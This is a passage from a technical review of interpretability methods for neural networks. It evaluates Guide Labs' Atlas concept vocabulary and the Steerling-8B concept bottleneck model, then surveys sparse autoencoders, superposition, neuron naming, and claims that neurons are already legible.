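The team organised the vocabulary using the Library of Congress Classification, which libraries use to arrange books by subject. Its outline has 6,517 categories, and the concepts fall into about 2,600 of them. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. Analysis, geometry and algebra account for over 3,700 concepts.

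These figures count each concept once, regardless of how much text it appears in. A science concept might appear in a handful of chunks and a concept from daily life in millions. Madsen and colleagues say that the distribution reflects the training corpus rather than an editorial choice, but someone chose that corpus, and the team chose to balance the sample across categories that included academic papers and mathematics. The clustering probably favoured science further, because it counted each distinct tag once however often it occurred, and technical fields have many distinct terms.

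The vocabulary depends on the corpus used to build it. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes a library of 16,790 concepts that Guide Labs built from educational web pages with an improved version of the pipeline. The concepts range from NASCAR to hepatitis C. The most common ones are of little use for telling chunks of text apart. For example, "matter-of-fact" applies to 84% of all chunks.

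### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can write a plausible label even for a cluster that means nothing to people. To check for this, Guide Labs ran a study in two phases, both based on the words most typical of each concept. They measured how typical a word *w* is of a concept *c* by its lift, P(*w* | *c*) / P(*w*), which is the word's frequency in chunks with the concept divided by its frequency in all chunks. If "orbit" makes up 1% of the words in chunks about orbital mechanics and 0.01% of words overall, its lift is 100.

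The first phase covered 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest branches of the classification and ten from the rest. Nine people saw only the lists of typical words. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. Of their 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2. Agreement between raters was moderate.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the same word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. The distractors were names of other concepts, chosen for a similar label or a nearby place in the classification. When there was no second human-written name, a deliberately vague filler took its place.

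| Source of the name | Mean fit (1–5) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas (written by Mistral) | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another participant | 3.50 | 402 |
| Distractor with a similar label | 2.72 | 205 |
| Distractor from a nearby category | 2.08 | 205 |
| Vague filler | 1.62 | 8 |

In direct comparisons, the Atlas name beat a human-written one 62% of the time. Its advantage was larger for concepts whose word lists people had found coherent, which suggests that Mistral's names described real patterns and weren't just attractive phrases.

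The study is large enough to support this average comparison, but too small to show that names across the whole vocabulary are reliable. Even if all 34 names had been perfect, a random sample of that size would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.4%, or about 2,800 concepts. The 55% figure is not an estimate for the whole vocabulary either, because only a tenth of the first-phase sample came from science. The human names are also a modest standard, because participants may have lacked the specialist knowledge that some concepts needed, and they worked from word lists alone, while Mistral had seen the original tags. A name can also fit a word list even if the annotator often applies the concept to the wrong passages.

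### Whose concepts are they?

People often mean different things by the same word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,800 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered questions about one animal or one politician. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two people chosen at random agreed only 50% of the time. The researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct versions of their concept. They put the chance that two people shared the same version at 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians.

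People were mostly unaware of this. They tended to expect about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did. In a second experiment, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

A shared vocabulary is still possible despite these differences. Two people can disagree about what a finch most resembles and still pick out the same bird, and *Avoiding Conflict* examines how speakers can coordinate without sharing concepts. The risk of misunderstanding is greater for concepts that require interpretation, such as "time pressure" in the study of fraudulent emails. Atlas's descriptions and lists of typical words may narrow how people interpret these concepts, but the human study did not test whether people would apply a concept to the same passages.

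A vocabulary written by one language model may also represent a narrow range of human views. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, had ten language models simulate groups of people who matched words with colours and judged similarity. No model's simulated individuals varied as much as real people do, and models trained further on human or AI preferences generally produced less variety. This evidence is indirect, because the models were much smaller than the one behind Atlas and simulating people is a different task from naming clusters. Still, Mistral wrote the tags, rated the clusters and named the concepts, and only a few human raters tested the names.

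Specialists could replace part of such a vocabulary with their own. Tapli and colleagues give the example of a haematologist who defines the features that matter for classifying blood cells. But any vocabulary drawn from human writing will lack names for patterns that a network detects but people have never described.

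## A language model that predicts through named concepts

No list of labelled concepts covers everything that helps a model predict text. In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck generative models, which add unknown concepts, learned without labels, to cover the rest. The model generates its output from the known and unknown concepts alone, and an extra loss penalizes overlap in the information the two groups carry. In 2025, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues extended concept bottlenecks to large language models.

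Ismail is also a co-founder of Guide Labs, which released Steerling-8B in February 2026. According to Madsen and colleagues, earlier interpretable designs were much smaller and had far fewer concepts. Guide Labs ran nearly all the published tests of Steerling-8B, so most of the results in this section are the developer's own.

### Splitting a hidden state into concepts

During training, a random share of the tokens in a passage is hidden, and Steerling-8B learns to predict them from the rest. To write text, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one at a time, always choosing the blank where its prediction has the highest confidence.

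The model's 32 layers form a transformer, the standard design for language models. In an ordinary transformer, the last hidden state **h** goes straight to the step that computes the logits. Guide Labs inserted a concept module between the two. One small network in the module reads **h** and gives each of the 33,732 known concepts from Atlas an activation *a* between 0 and 1. Another does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, with activations *b*. Every concept also has its own learned direction, **K** for a known concept and **U** for an unknown one. The module multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results:

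**k** = Σ *a*ᵢ**K**ᵢ  **u** = Σ *b*ⱼ**U**ⱼ  **ε** = **h** − **k** − **u**

The residual **ε** is whatever the two sums leave over. The module passes **k** + **u** + **ε** to the output step, which multiplies it by the stored numbers **w** for each possible token *y*. The logit is therefore a sum of three parts:

logit(*y*) = **k**·**w**_y + **u**·**w**_y + **ε**·**w**_y

The first two parts break down further into one term per concept. In the toy model that completes "The capital of France is", the hidden state was (2, 1), and the numbers were (3, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 2) for "Rome". A concept module might split that state as follows.

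| Component | Activation | Direction | Share of hidden state | Adds to "Paris" | Adds to "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: "France" | 0.8 | (1.5, 0) | (1.2, 0) | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Known: "Capital cities" | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | (2, 1) | 7.0 | 4.0 |

Deleting "France" lowers the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" by exactly 3.6 and 1.2, matching the table. The real module keeps only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each position, so a breakdown lists at most 160 concepts.

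Unknown concepts have no names at first, but people can inspect them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for the word "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode (garbled characters).

### The sum is exact whatever the concepts mean

The residual is defined as what the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. Suppose the module replaced "France" with a useless concept called "Lawnmowers", with an activation of 0.8 and the direction (0, 1). The residual would become (1.4, −0.6), and the logit for "Paris" would still be 7, including 0.8 from "Lawnmowers" and 3.6 from the residual. The breakdown would still be exact, but it would be worthless as an explanation.

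When someone deletes "France", the residual has to keep its old value of (0.2, 0.2). If the module recomputed it, the residual would grow to (1.4, 0.2), restoring everything the edit removed, and "Paris" would return to 7.

So the architecture guarantees the addition, but the match between concepts and their names depends on training. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that a property built into a model's architecture holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, whereas a training loss only encourages a property.

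Another limit is that the module comes after all 32 layers. It can show that "France" added 3.6 to a logit, but not how the layers determined from the prompt that France was relevant. If the model multiplies two numbers or draws a conclusion from three sentences, those steps happen inside the transformer, and the module receives only the result.

### Four losses

Steerling-8B's training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight in the main run.

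The language modelling loss measures how well the model predicts the hidden tokens from the module's output, regardless of what the concepts mean.

The concept loss compares the known activations with Atlas's labels. The labels cover whole chunks of text, but the module produces activations for single tokens, so training needs a rule to connect them. It treats each activation as the probability that the concept is present at that token, and computes the probability that it is present at one or more of the chunk's hidden tokens:

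*p*(chunk) = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ)

With three hidden tokens and activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 1 − 0.9×0.8×0.3 ≈ 0.78. The loss is low if this number is near 1 for the concepts on the chunk's list and near 0 for all others.

One strong activation can satisfy the rule, which suits a concept that appears in a single phrase. But a hundred hidden tokens with activations of only 0.015 each also give 0.78. The concept loss doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't by itself train the model to identify which words express a concept.

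The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever the labelled ones leave out. Training adds up the directions of all the concepts on the chunk's list, each at full strength, subtracts the total from **h**, and penalises the squared distance between the remainder and **u**. In the toy example, if both "France" and "Capital cities" are on the list, their directions add up to (1.9, 0.8) and leave (0.1, 0.2) for the unknown concepts to match. Since **u** is (0.4, 0.4), the loss is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. This loss shrinks the residual by making the unknown concepts absorb more, including anything the annotator failed to label.

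The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones by penalising any tendency for entries of **u** to rise or fall with entries of **k** across the hidden positions. It penalises only this correlation, so it would miss more complicated forms of dependence. The correlation itself also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run.

Alongside these losses, training uses dropout to discourage the model from relying on the residual, **ε**. Dropout blanks out a random part of **ε**, about 10% in the main run of 1.2 trillion tokens and 30% in mid-training, a second stage of 150 billion tokens.

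A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Concepts with a non-zero contribution do have some effect, because removing one must change the logits. But a concept's name may not describe the part of it that changes the logits.

### Teacher forcing

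The loss for the final output can push extra information into the concepts, as it can in a jointly trained bird classifier. Koh and colleagues' independent training avoids this, but the final layer is then not trained on the predicted concepts it receives in use.

Guide Labs compromised with teacher forcing, which sometimes replaces the model's predicted concepts with the annotator's labels before the output step. At the start of the main run, the labels replaced the predictions every time. By the midpoint they did so half the time, and the rate stayed there for the rest of the run. Guide Labs reduced it to zero in mid-training because no labels are available when the model is in use. The unknown concepts have no labels, so training substituted the remainder from the reconstruction loss.

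A test on a smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, suggests that this matters a good deal. Madsen and colleagues compared a version that kept the rate at half with one that reduced it to zero during the main run. On a five-point scale for how well the known concepts matched their names, the first reached about 3.7 and the second stalled near 2.6. Both predicted text equally well, so ordinary capability tests would not have detected the difference.

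### How much of a prediction goes through the concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a logit by ignoring plus and minus signs and dividing the known and unknown parts by all three:

share = (|**k**·**w**_y| + |**u**·**w**_y|) / (|**k**·**w**_y| + |**u**·**w**_y| + |**ε**·**w**_y|)

For "Paris" in the toy example, the known concepts add 4.6, the unknown concept 1.6 and the residual 0.8, so the concepts' share is 6.2/7 = 0.89. Steerling-8B averaged 0.876 on held-out text after mid-training.

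This number includes the contributions of both known and unknown concepts, so it is not the share of the prediction that people can understand. There are three times as many unknown concepts as known ones. If the known concepts in the example added 0.2 to the logit and the unknown one added 6.0, the share would still be 0.89, but named concepts would account for only 3% of the logit. The figure of "over 84%" in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also doesn't separate the two groups.

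A test on the smaller model shows that the unknown concepts contribute a substantial part of the combined share. Guide Labs compressed the table of unknown directions to save memory, making it about 15 times smaller at full scale. This lowered the share from about 0.90 to 0.80, although the design of the known concepts had not changed. The test does not measure how the remaining 0.80 divides between known and unknown concepts, which matters more than the combined share to a person correcting errors.

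Ignoring the signs can also hide the residual's importance. Suppose the known concepts add 10 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1. The concept share is 95%, but the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2.

In an outside evaluation, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran Steerling-8B on 400 short medical cases. They found that 99.92% of known-concept activations were below 0.01 and concluded that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's internal representation. But the module is designed to use only 32 of its 33,732 known concepts at each position, and the remaining 0.08% is about 27 concepts. A concept's contribution also depends on its direction, so a few active concepts could account for much of a logit. The evaluation also found that editing medically relevant concepts worked no better than editing random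 ones. This is stronger evidence against the module, but it concerns control over the output, not how much the concepts contribute to it.

### Do the concepts match their names?

To check the names, Madsen and colleagues took a sample of known concepts, multiplied each concept's direction by each token's stored numbers, and listed the tokens that the concept promoted most. They used Mistral to rate from 1 to 5 how well these tokens fitted the concept's label and description. For instance, a concept for academic publishers should promote tokens such as "Wiley" and "ISBN". The average rating was 3.77, where 3 means that some tokens are relevant but many are off-topic, and 4 means that most fit.

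Mistral also wrote the labels it judged. As with the human ratings of Atlas's names, a good fit to a list of words does not show that a concept becomes active in the right passages.

The module's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that it detects concepts reliably, because the loss averages over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If each chunk had ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same low probability would have a loss of about 0.003.

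Guide Labs gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2%. AUC is the chance that a concept scores higher where it is present than where it is absent, and guessing would give 50%. With so many concepts, though, a small error rate still leaves many false candidates. If 3.8% of the absent concepts outscored a present one within a single chunk, nearly 1,300 would rank above it, and it would not be among the 32 the module keeps.

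### Comparison with ordinary language models

Madsen and colleagues compare the mid-trained Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks. It also separates out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because it strongly affects the ranking.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average of all seven | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
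|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6% | 44.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2% | 13.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3% | 17.4% | 54.6% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8% | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4% | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0% | 48.7% | 61.9% |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 percentage points below the six models' average (11% in relative terms). It outperforms LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on the full set, but only because of GSM8K. That lead is due in large part to mid-training, which added mathematics to the training data and raised the GSM8K score from 14% to 44%. LLaDA 8B, the closest model in design because it also learns by filling in blanks, scores 10 points higher with about twice the compute.

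The gap is wider after training to follow instructions. On six benchmarks, the instruction-trained Steerling-8B averages 33.6%, compared with 45.4% for five similar models.

Basu and colleagues' medical cases provide a small outside check. The February version of Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the dangerous cases as urgent but also 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, flagged 45% of the dangerous cases and 16% of the harmless ones. The comparison was uneven because Qwen had been trained to follow instructions and that version of Steerling-8B had not. The keyword-based scoring also missed many of Qwen's correct warnings.

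None of these comparisons isolates any performance loss caused by the concept module, because the models also differ in training data, compute and method. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses clearly had other causes. For example, late in the main run, training hid too many tokens at once, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The score recovered during mid-training.

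### Is the cost of interpretability fixed?

Isolating the module's effect requires training the same model with and without it. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) did this at three model sizes in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* and called interpretability a "fixed tax", a small penalty that does not grow with the model. Madsen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale and reported "the same slope and a small constant gap".

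They trained four families of models. One used the ordinary method of predicting the next token, one used Steerling-8B's fill-in-the-blanks method, and the other two combined each method with the concept module. For each family, they set four compute budgets, trained several model sizes at each, and estimated the lowest loss achievable with each budget. They fitted a power law in which this loss is proportional to compute raised to an exponent. An exponent of −0.060 means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 13%. The table also gives the loss floor, which is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The ranges are 90% intervals.

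| Family | Loss exponent | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next token, with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Fill in blanks | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Fill in blanks, with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The models with concepts improve faster as they grow, and within each pair the intervals for the loss exponent do not overlap. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the slopes differ because the module handicaps the smallest models. It increases the smallest one from 9 million weights to 83 million, and most of the additional weights do little for prediction. This handicap shrinks as the models grow, which makes the fitted line steeper. Their explanation is more plausible than extrapolating the exponents, which would imply that models with concepts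 eventually predict text better than models without them. If they are right, the slopes are of little use for estimating the gap that will remain at large sizes.

A second exponent describes how fast the best model size grows with the compute budget. For next-token models, it rose from 0.53 without concepts to 0.62 with them, and again the intervals do not overlap. For fill-in-the-blanks models, it was 0.63 without concepts, but the paper gives conflicting values with concepts, 0.686 and 0.503.

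Madsen and colleagues describe the study as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but budgets within each family differ by a factor of only 17 or 31. Models with and without concepts can be compared at similar budgets only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6×10²² operations, about 760 times the top of that range, and its evaluation includes no matching model without concepts.

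Even a constant gap in loss could take a lot of compute to close. With an exponent of −0.060, a model whose loss is 2% too high needs about 39% more compute.

Guide Labs also used its small models to forecast Steerling-8B's loss, with a formula that adds the loss floor to one term that falls with model size and another that falls with the amount of training text. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72. This is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, and much closer than the 2.25 that a simple power law gives. The model typically gave the right token roughly 10% less probability than forecast. Developers can therefore plan this kind of model from small experiments. The result does not show how much the module worsens the model's predictions, since a forecast for models with concepts could be perfect whether that effect was large or small.

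The same small models support Madsen and colleagues' claim that interpretability improves with scale. Both the concept share and the match with names rose with compute, though the trends were noisy. Steerling-8B scored slightly below the forecasts from compute, with a concept share of 0.876 rather than the predicted 0.915 and a name-match score of 3.77 rather than 3.87.

### What the low cost depends on

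The module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights and would fall below 1% in the largest models, partly because the vocabulary stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. But Guide Labs hopes to expand the vocabulary to millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two lists of 4,096 weights, one to detect it and one for its direction, so a million of them would need about 8.2 billion weights, roughly as many as Steerling-8B has. A vocabulary that large would therefore need a design that uses fewer weights per concept.

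The small loss in performance also depends on keeping the residual. Ismail and colleagues reported that a design without one, in which the concepts had to rebuild the entire hidden state, performed almost as well as an ordinary model. But when Madsen and colleagues later trained a model with 1.5 billion weights without the residual, it predicted text clearly worse throughout training. Its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

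Guide Labs' software notes call the residual a "small correction term", and the February announcement says that deleting it from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results can be consistent, because a model may need the residual while it learns and rely on it less afterwards, particularly if dropout has trained it to work with parts missing. Deleting the residual still leaves all the unknown concepts in place, so a harder test would delete those too and measure how well the model predicts text from its 33,732 named concepts alone.

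## Making or finding units with a single meaning, and naming them afterwards

People can name Steerling-8B's unknown concepts only by inspecting them after training. Some researchers take this approach to a whole network, without listing any concepts in advance. They either train a network so that each unit has a single meaning, or search an ordinary network for units that already do. A person or a language model then works out what each unit responds to and names it. The network can therefore form units for things nobody has listed, but nothing ensures that those units match ideas people already have.

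### Training that makes units specialise

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2018) introduced an early method for image recognition. It works on filters, units that each scan an image for one pattern and produce a map of their activation at each position. An added filter loss compares each map with a set of templates. Most of the templates have a single peak, each in a different place, and one is blank. The loss is low if a filter's maps have one clear peak for images of one category, such as cats, and stay blank for everything else. Training determines which part of the cat each filter responds to, without any part labels, and people then name the filter by looking at where it peaks. These networks were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones at telling one category from everything else, though they did well with several categories. The loss assumes that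 a concept is a part with a place in an image, so it doesn't carry over directly to text.

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman made hidden states discrete in *Codebook Features* (2023). At each layer, their network compares the hidden state with a stored list of vectors, called codes, and passes on only the sum of the few most similar ones. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1), the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the network may keep one. The closest in direction is (1, 1), so the next layer receives (1, 1) and the difference between the two entries is lost. A code is either on or off, so it is more like a symbol than a graded activation is. People name a code by reading the passages that activate it. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, note that codebooks gave interpretable features in a language model with 410 million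 weights, but that codebook layers are wide, which is inefficient in an otherwise narrow network.

Another option is to restrict the connections between units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so each unit depends on only a few others. They could then trace how a small model closes a string in Python code with the same quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention step copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The researchers name units by their roles in such a circuit, which is stronger evidence for a name than a list of inputs the unit responds to. But Mack and colleagues cite an estimate that these models take 100 to 1,000 times as much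 compute to train as ordinary ones of similar ability.

Mack and colleagues' own design, the parity bottleneck, needs less compute. It rewrites the hidden state entering one component of every layer as a sum of a few directions from a very large, fixed dictionary. The component receives only that sum, so the features are native, meaning that the model computes with them. The attention steps, which move information between positions, have no such bottleneck.

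The model computes each feature's direction from the feature's number when needed, because storing a large dictionary for every layer and loading it from memory would be slow. The number is written in binary, so feature 5 is 101. Each entry of a direction has its own fixed set of digit positions, and the entry is positive if those positions hold an even number of ones and negative if they hold an odd number. For feature 5, an entry that uses the first and third digits is positive, and one that uses only the first digit is negative. With well-chosen positions, any two directions are nearly perpendicular. In the larger of the two model sizes, their overlap is at most about 0.045, where 1 would mean identical. The model also arranges its features in a hierarchy and scores a lower feature only if one directly above it is active.

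The direction for feature 5 has no meaning before training. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that a network will develop interpretable features in any dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions, as long as only a few can be active at once. The positive and negative activations of one feature usually had unrelated meanings, so the researchers count them as two features.

A parity model with 1.3 billion weights needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.81, while an ordinary model of the same size reached 2.83 after 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that the full cost of training is 8 to 14 times that of an ordinary model. The parity features did at least as well as those of a sparse autoencoder on probing tests, and better on steering and fine-grained interventions. They also showed less absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific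 one activates instead. These models are about the size of GPT-2 (2019), so the training cost at the size of current models is uncertain.

### Superposition in two dimensions

Most networks in use have had no such training. One explanation for units with mixed meanings is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea by fitting five concepts into two neurons. For a simpler example with three concepts, let "scientist" be the direction (1, 0), "Germany" (−0.5, 0.87) and "recipe" (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are evenly spaced around a circle. To read a concept, the network projects the hidden state onto that concept's direction and treats the concept as absent if the result is negative.

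| What is present | Hidden state | Reading for "scientist" | Reading for "Germany" | Reading for "recipe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Germany | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Scientist and Germany | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. When two occur together, each comes out at half strength, and three cancel out completely. Superposition is therefore useful only if the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most things people write about. Superposition also makes single units hard to interpret. For example, the second entry rises for Germany and falls for recipes, so no single name covers both.

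According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, units can also be mixed (polysemantic) without superposition, if the network's features lie along directions that don't line up with its units.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts

A sparse autoencoder has one unit for each direction in its dictionary. It computes an activation *a*ᵢ for every unit from the hidden state **h**, none of them negative, and then rebuilds **h** by adding up the directions **d**ᵢ in those proportions. Training adjusts both steps to minimise

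‖**h** − Σ *a*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *a*ᵢ

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the hidden state. The second penalises activations, with a weight λ that the designer chooses. Some versions instead fix how many units may be active.

The penalty is essential because the same hidden state can be rebuilt in more than one way. Suppose the dictionary holds the three directions from the example and the hidden state is (−0.5, 0.87). One unit of "Germany" rebuilds it exactly, but so does 1.5 of "Germany" plus 0.5 of "scientist" and 0.5 of "recipe", because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The activations sum to 1 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the penalty is lower for "Germany" alone. In a real model, the directions are unknown at the start, and the autoencoder has to find a dictionary that allows short sums across millions of hidden states. Mack and colleagues cite a report of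 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The rebuilt hidden states lose information, and the part the dictionary misses is called the residual. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder of the time at one layer made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a computation through several layers would require several autoencoders, and their errors could add up.

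### Giving a unit its name

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues named the units of image networks using images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They scored the unit against each concept by dividing the area where the marked places and the concept's outlines overlapped by the total area that either covered. If a unit's marked places cover 100,000 pixels, dogs cover 150,000 and 50,000 belong to both, the unit's score for "dog" is 50,000/200,000 = 0.25. They named each unit after its highest-scoring concept, provided the score exceeded 0.04.

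That threshold is low. If the unit and the dogs each covered 100,000 pixels, an overlap of 8,000 would be enough, even though 92% of what the unit highlights would not be dog. The names also come only from the labelled collection, so a unit that responds to fur might be labelled "dog" if nobody had outlined fur.

Language models can propose names without choosing from a fixed list. In a method that OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 reads passages marked with a unit's activations and writes a short explanation of what activates the unit. GPT-4 then uses only that explanation to predict the unit's activations on other passages, and the explanation is scored by how closely the predictions match the real activations.

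A name based on what activates a unit can miss what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model that promotes the word "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in unrelated prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Its inputs seem to mix computer security and scripture, but its effect on the output is easy to name, and someone who wanted to correct the model's answers would need to know that effect.

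### Different dictionaries for the same hidden states

The sparsity penalty can also make training favour a single unit for a combination of concepts, even when the network represents the concepts separately. In the two-dimensional example, a passage about Einstein might have the hidden state (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the "scientist" and "Germany" directions. Rebuilding it from those two directions takes a total activation of 2. If the dictionary has room for a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), a single "Einstein" unit can rebuild it with a total activation of 1.

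Leask and colleagues found that single units in real sparse autoencoders can combine several concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), they trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned. It split a unit for Einstein into units for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Autoencoders with more units also contained information that smaller ones lacked, so no particular size gave the right list of concepts.

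Even dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same model, can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 units each, the dictionaries shared only around 30% of their features. If a researcher named every unit in one, most of the names would not apply to any unit in the other.

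In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues questioned whether training the dictionary achieves much. They first tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and came equally close on probing and on editing the model's output. A dictionary can therefore produce nameable units and useful edits without having found the parts the network computes with, so high scores on these tests are poor evidence that it has found them.

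Researchers often use "feature" for three things that Mack and colleagues distinguish: directions that an autoencoder returns, components that later computation depends on, and properties of the data such as "is a noun". Random directions work well for the parity model because it learns to compute with them. The directions would probably have different meanings after a second training run, but it would still be clear which features each model used.

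### The case that neurons are already legible

Dictionaries became popular because the network's own units seemed to mix too many meanings to be named. Each layer of a transformer contains a wide set of units, called neurons, and applies a function to each one separately. Their activations feed into the hidden state that the layer passes on. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The OpenAI project found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

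The best-known mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, an image network that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines in detail. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual interpretation, given in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars share no feature that would explain the response.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind that example, argued that they had misread it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. This reading can be tested by checking whether the neuron also responds to V shapes on things that are neither cats nor cars.

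In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues more broadly that networks group related things and do not mix unrelated ones to save space. *Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata had thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read back, but now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

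Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 was interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. Under superposition, smaller networks should have more neurons that mix unrelated things, so this is the essay's most direct evidence against superposition, at least for this network.

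Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so each neuron has two. About another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and notes that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

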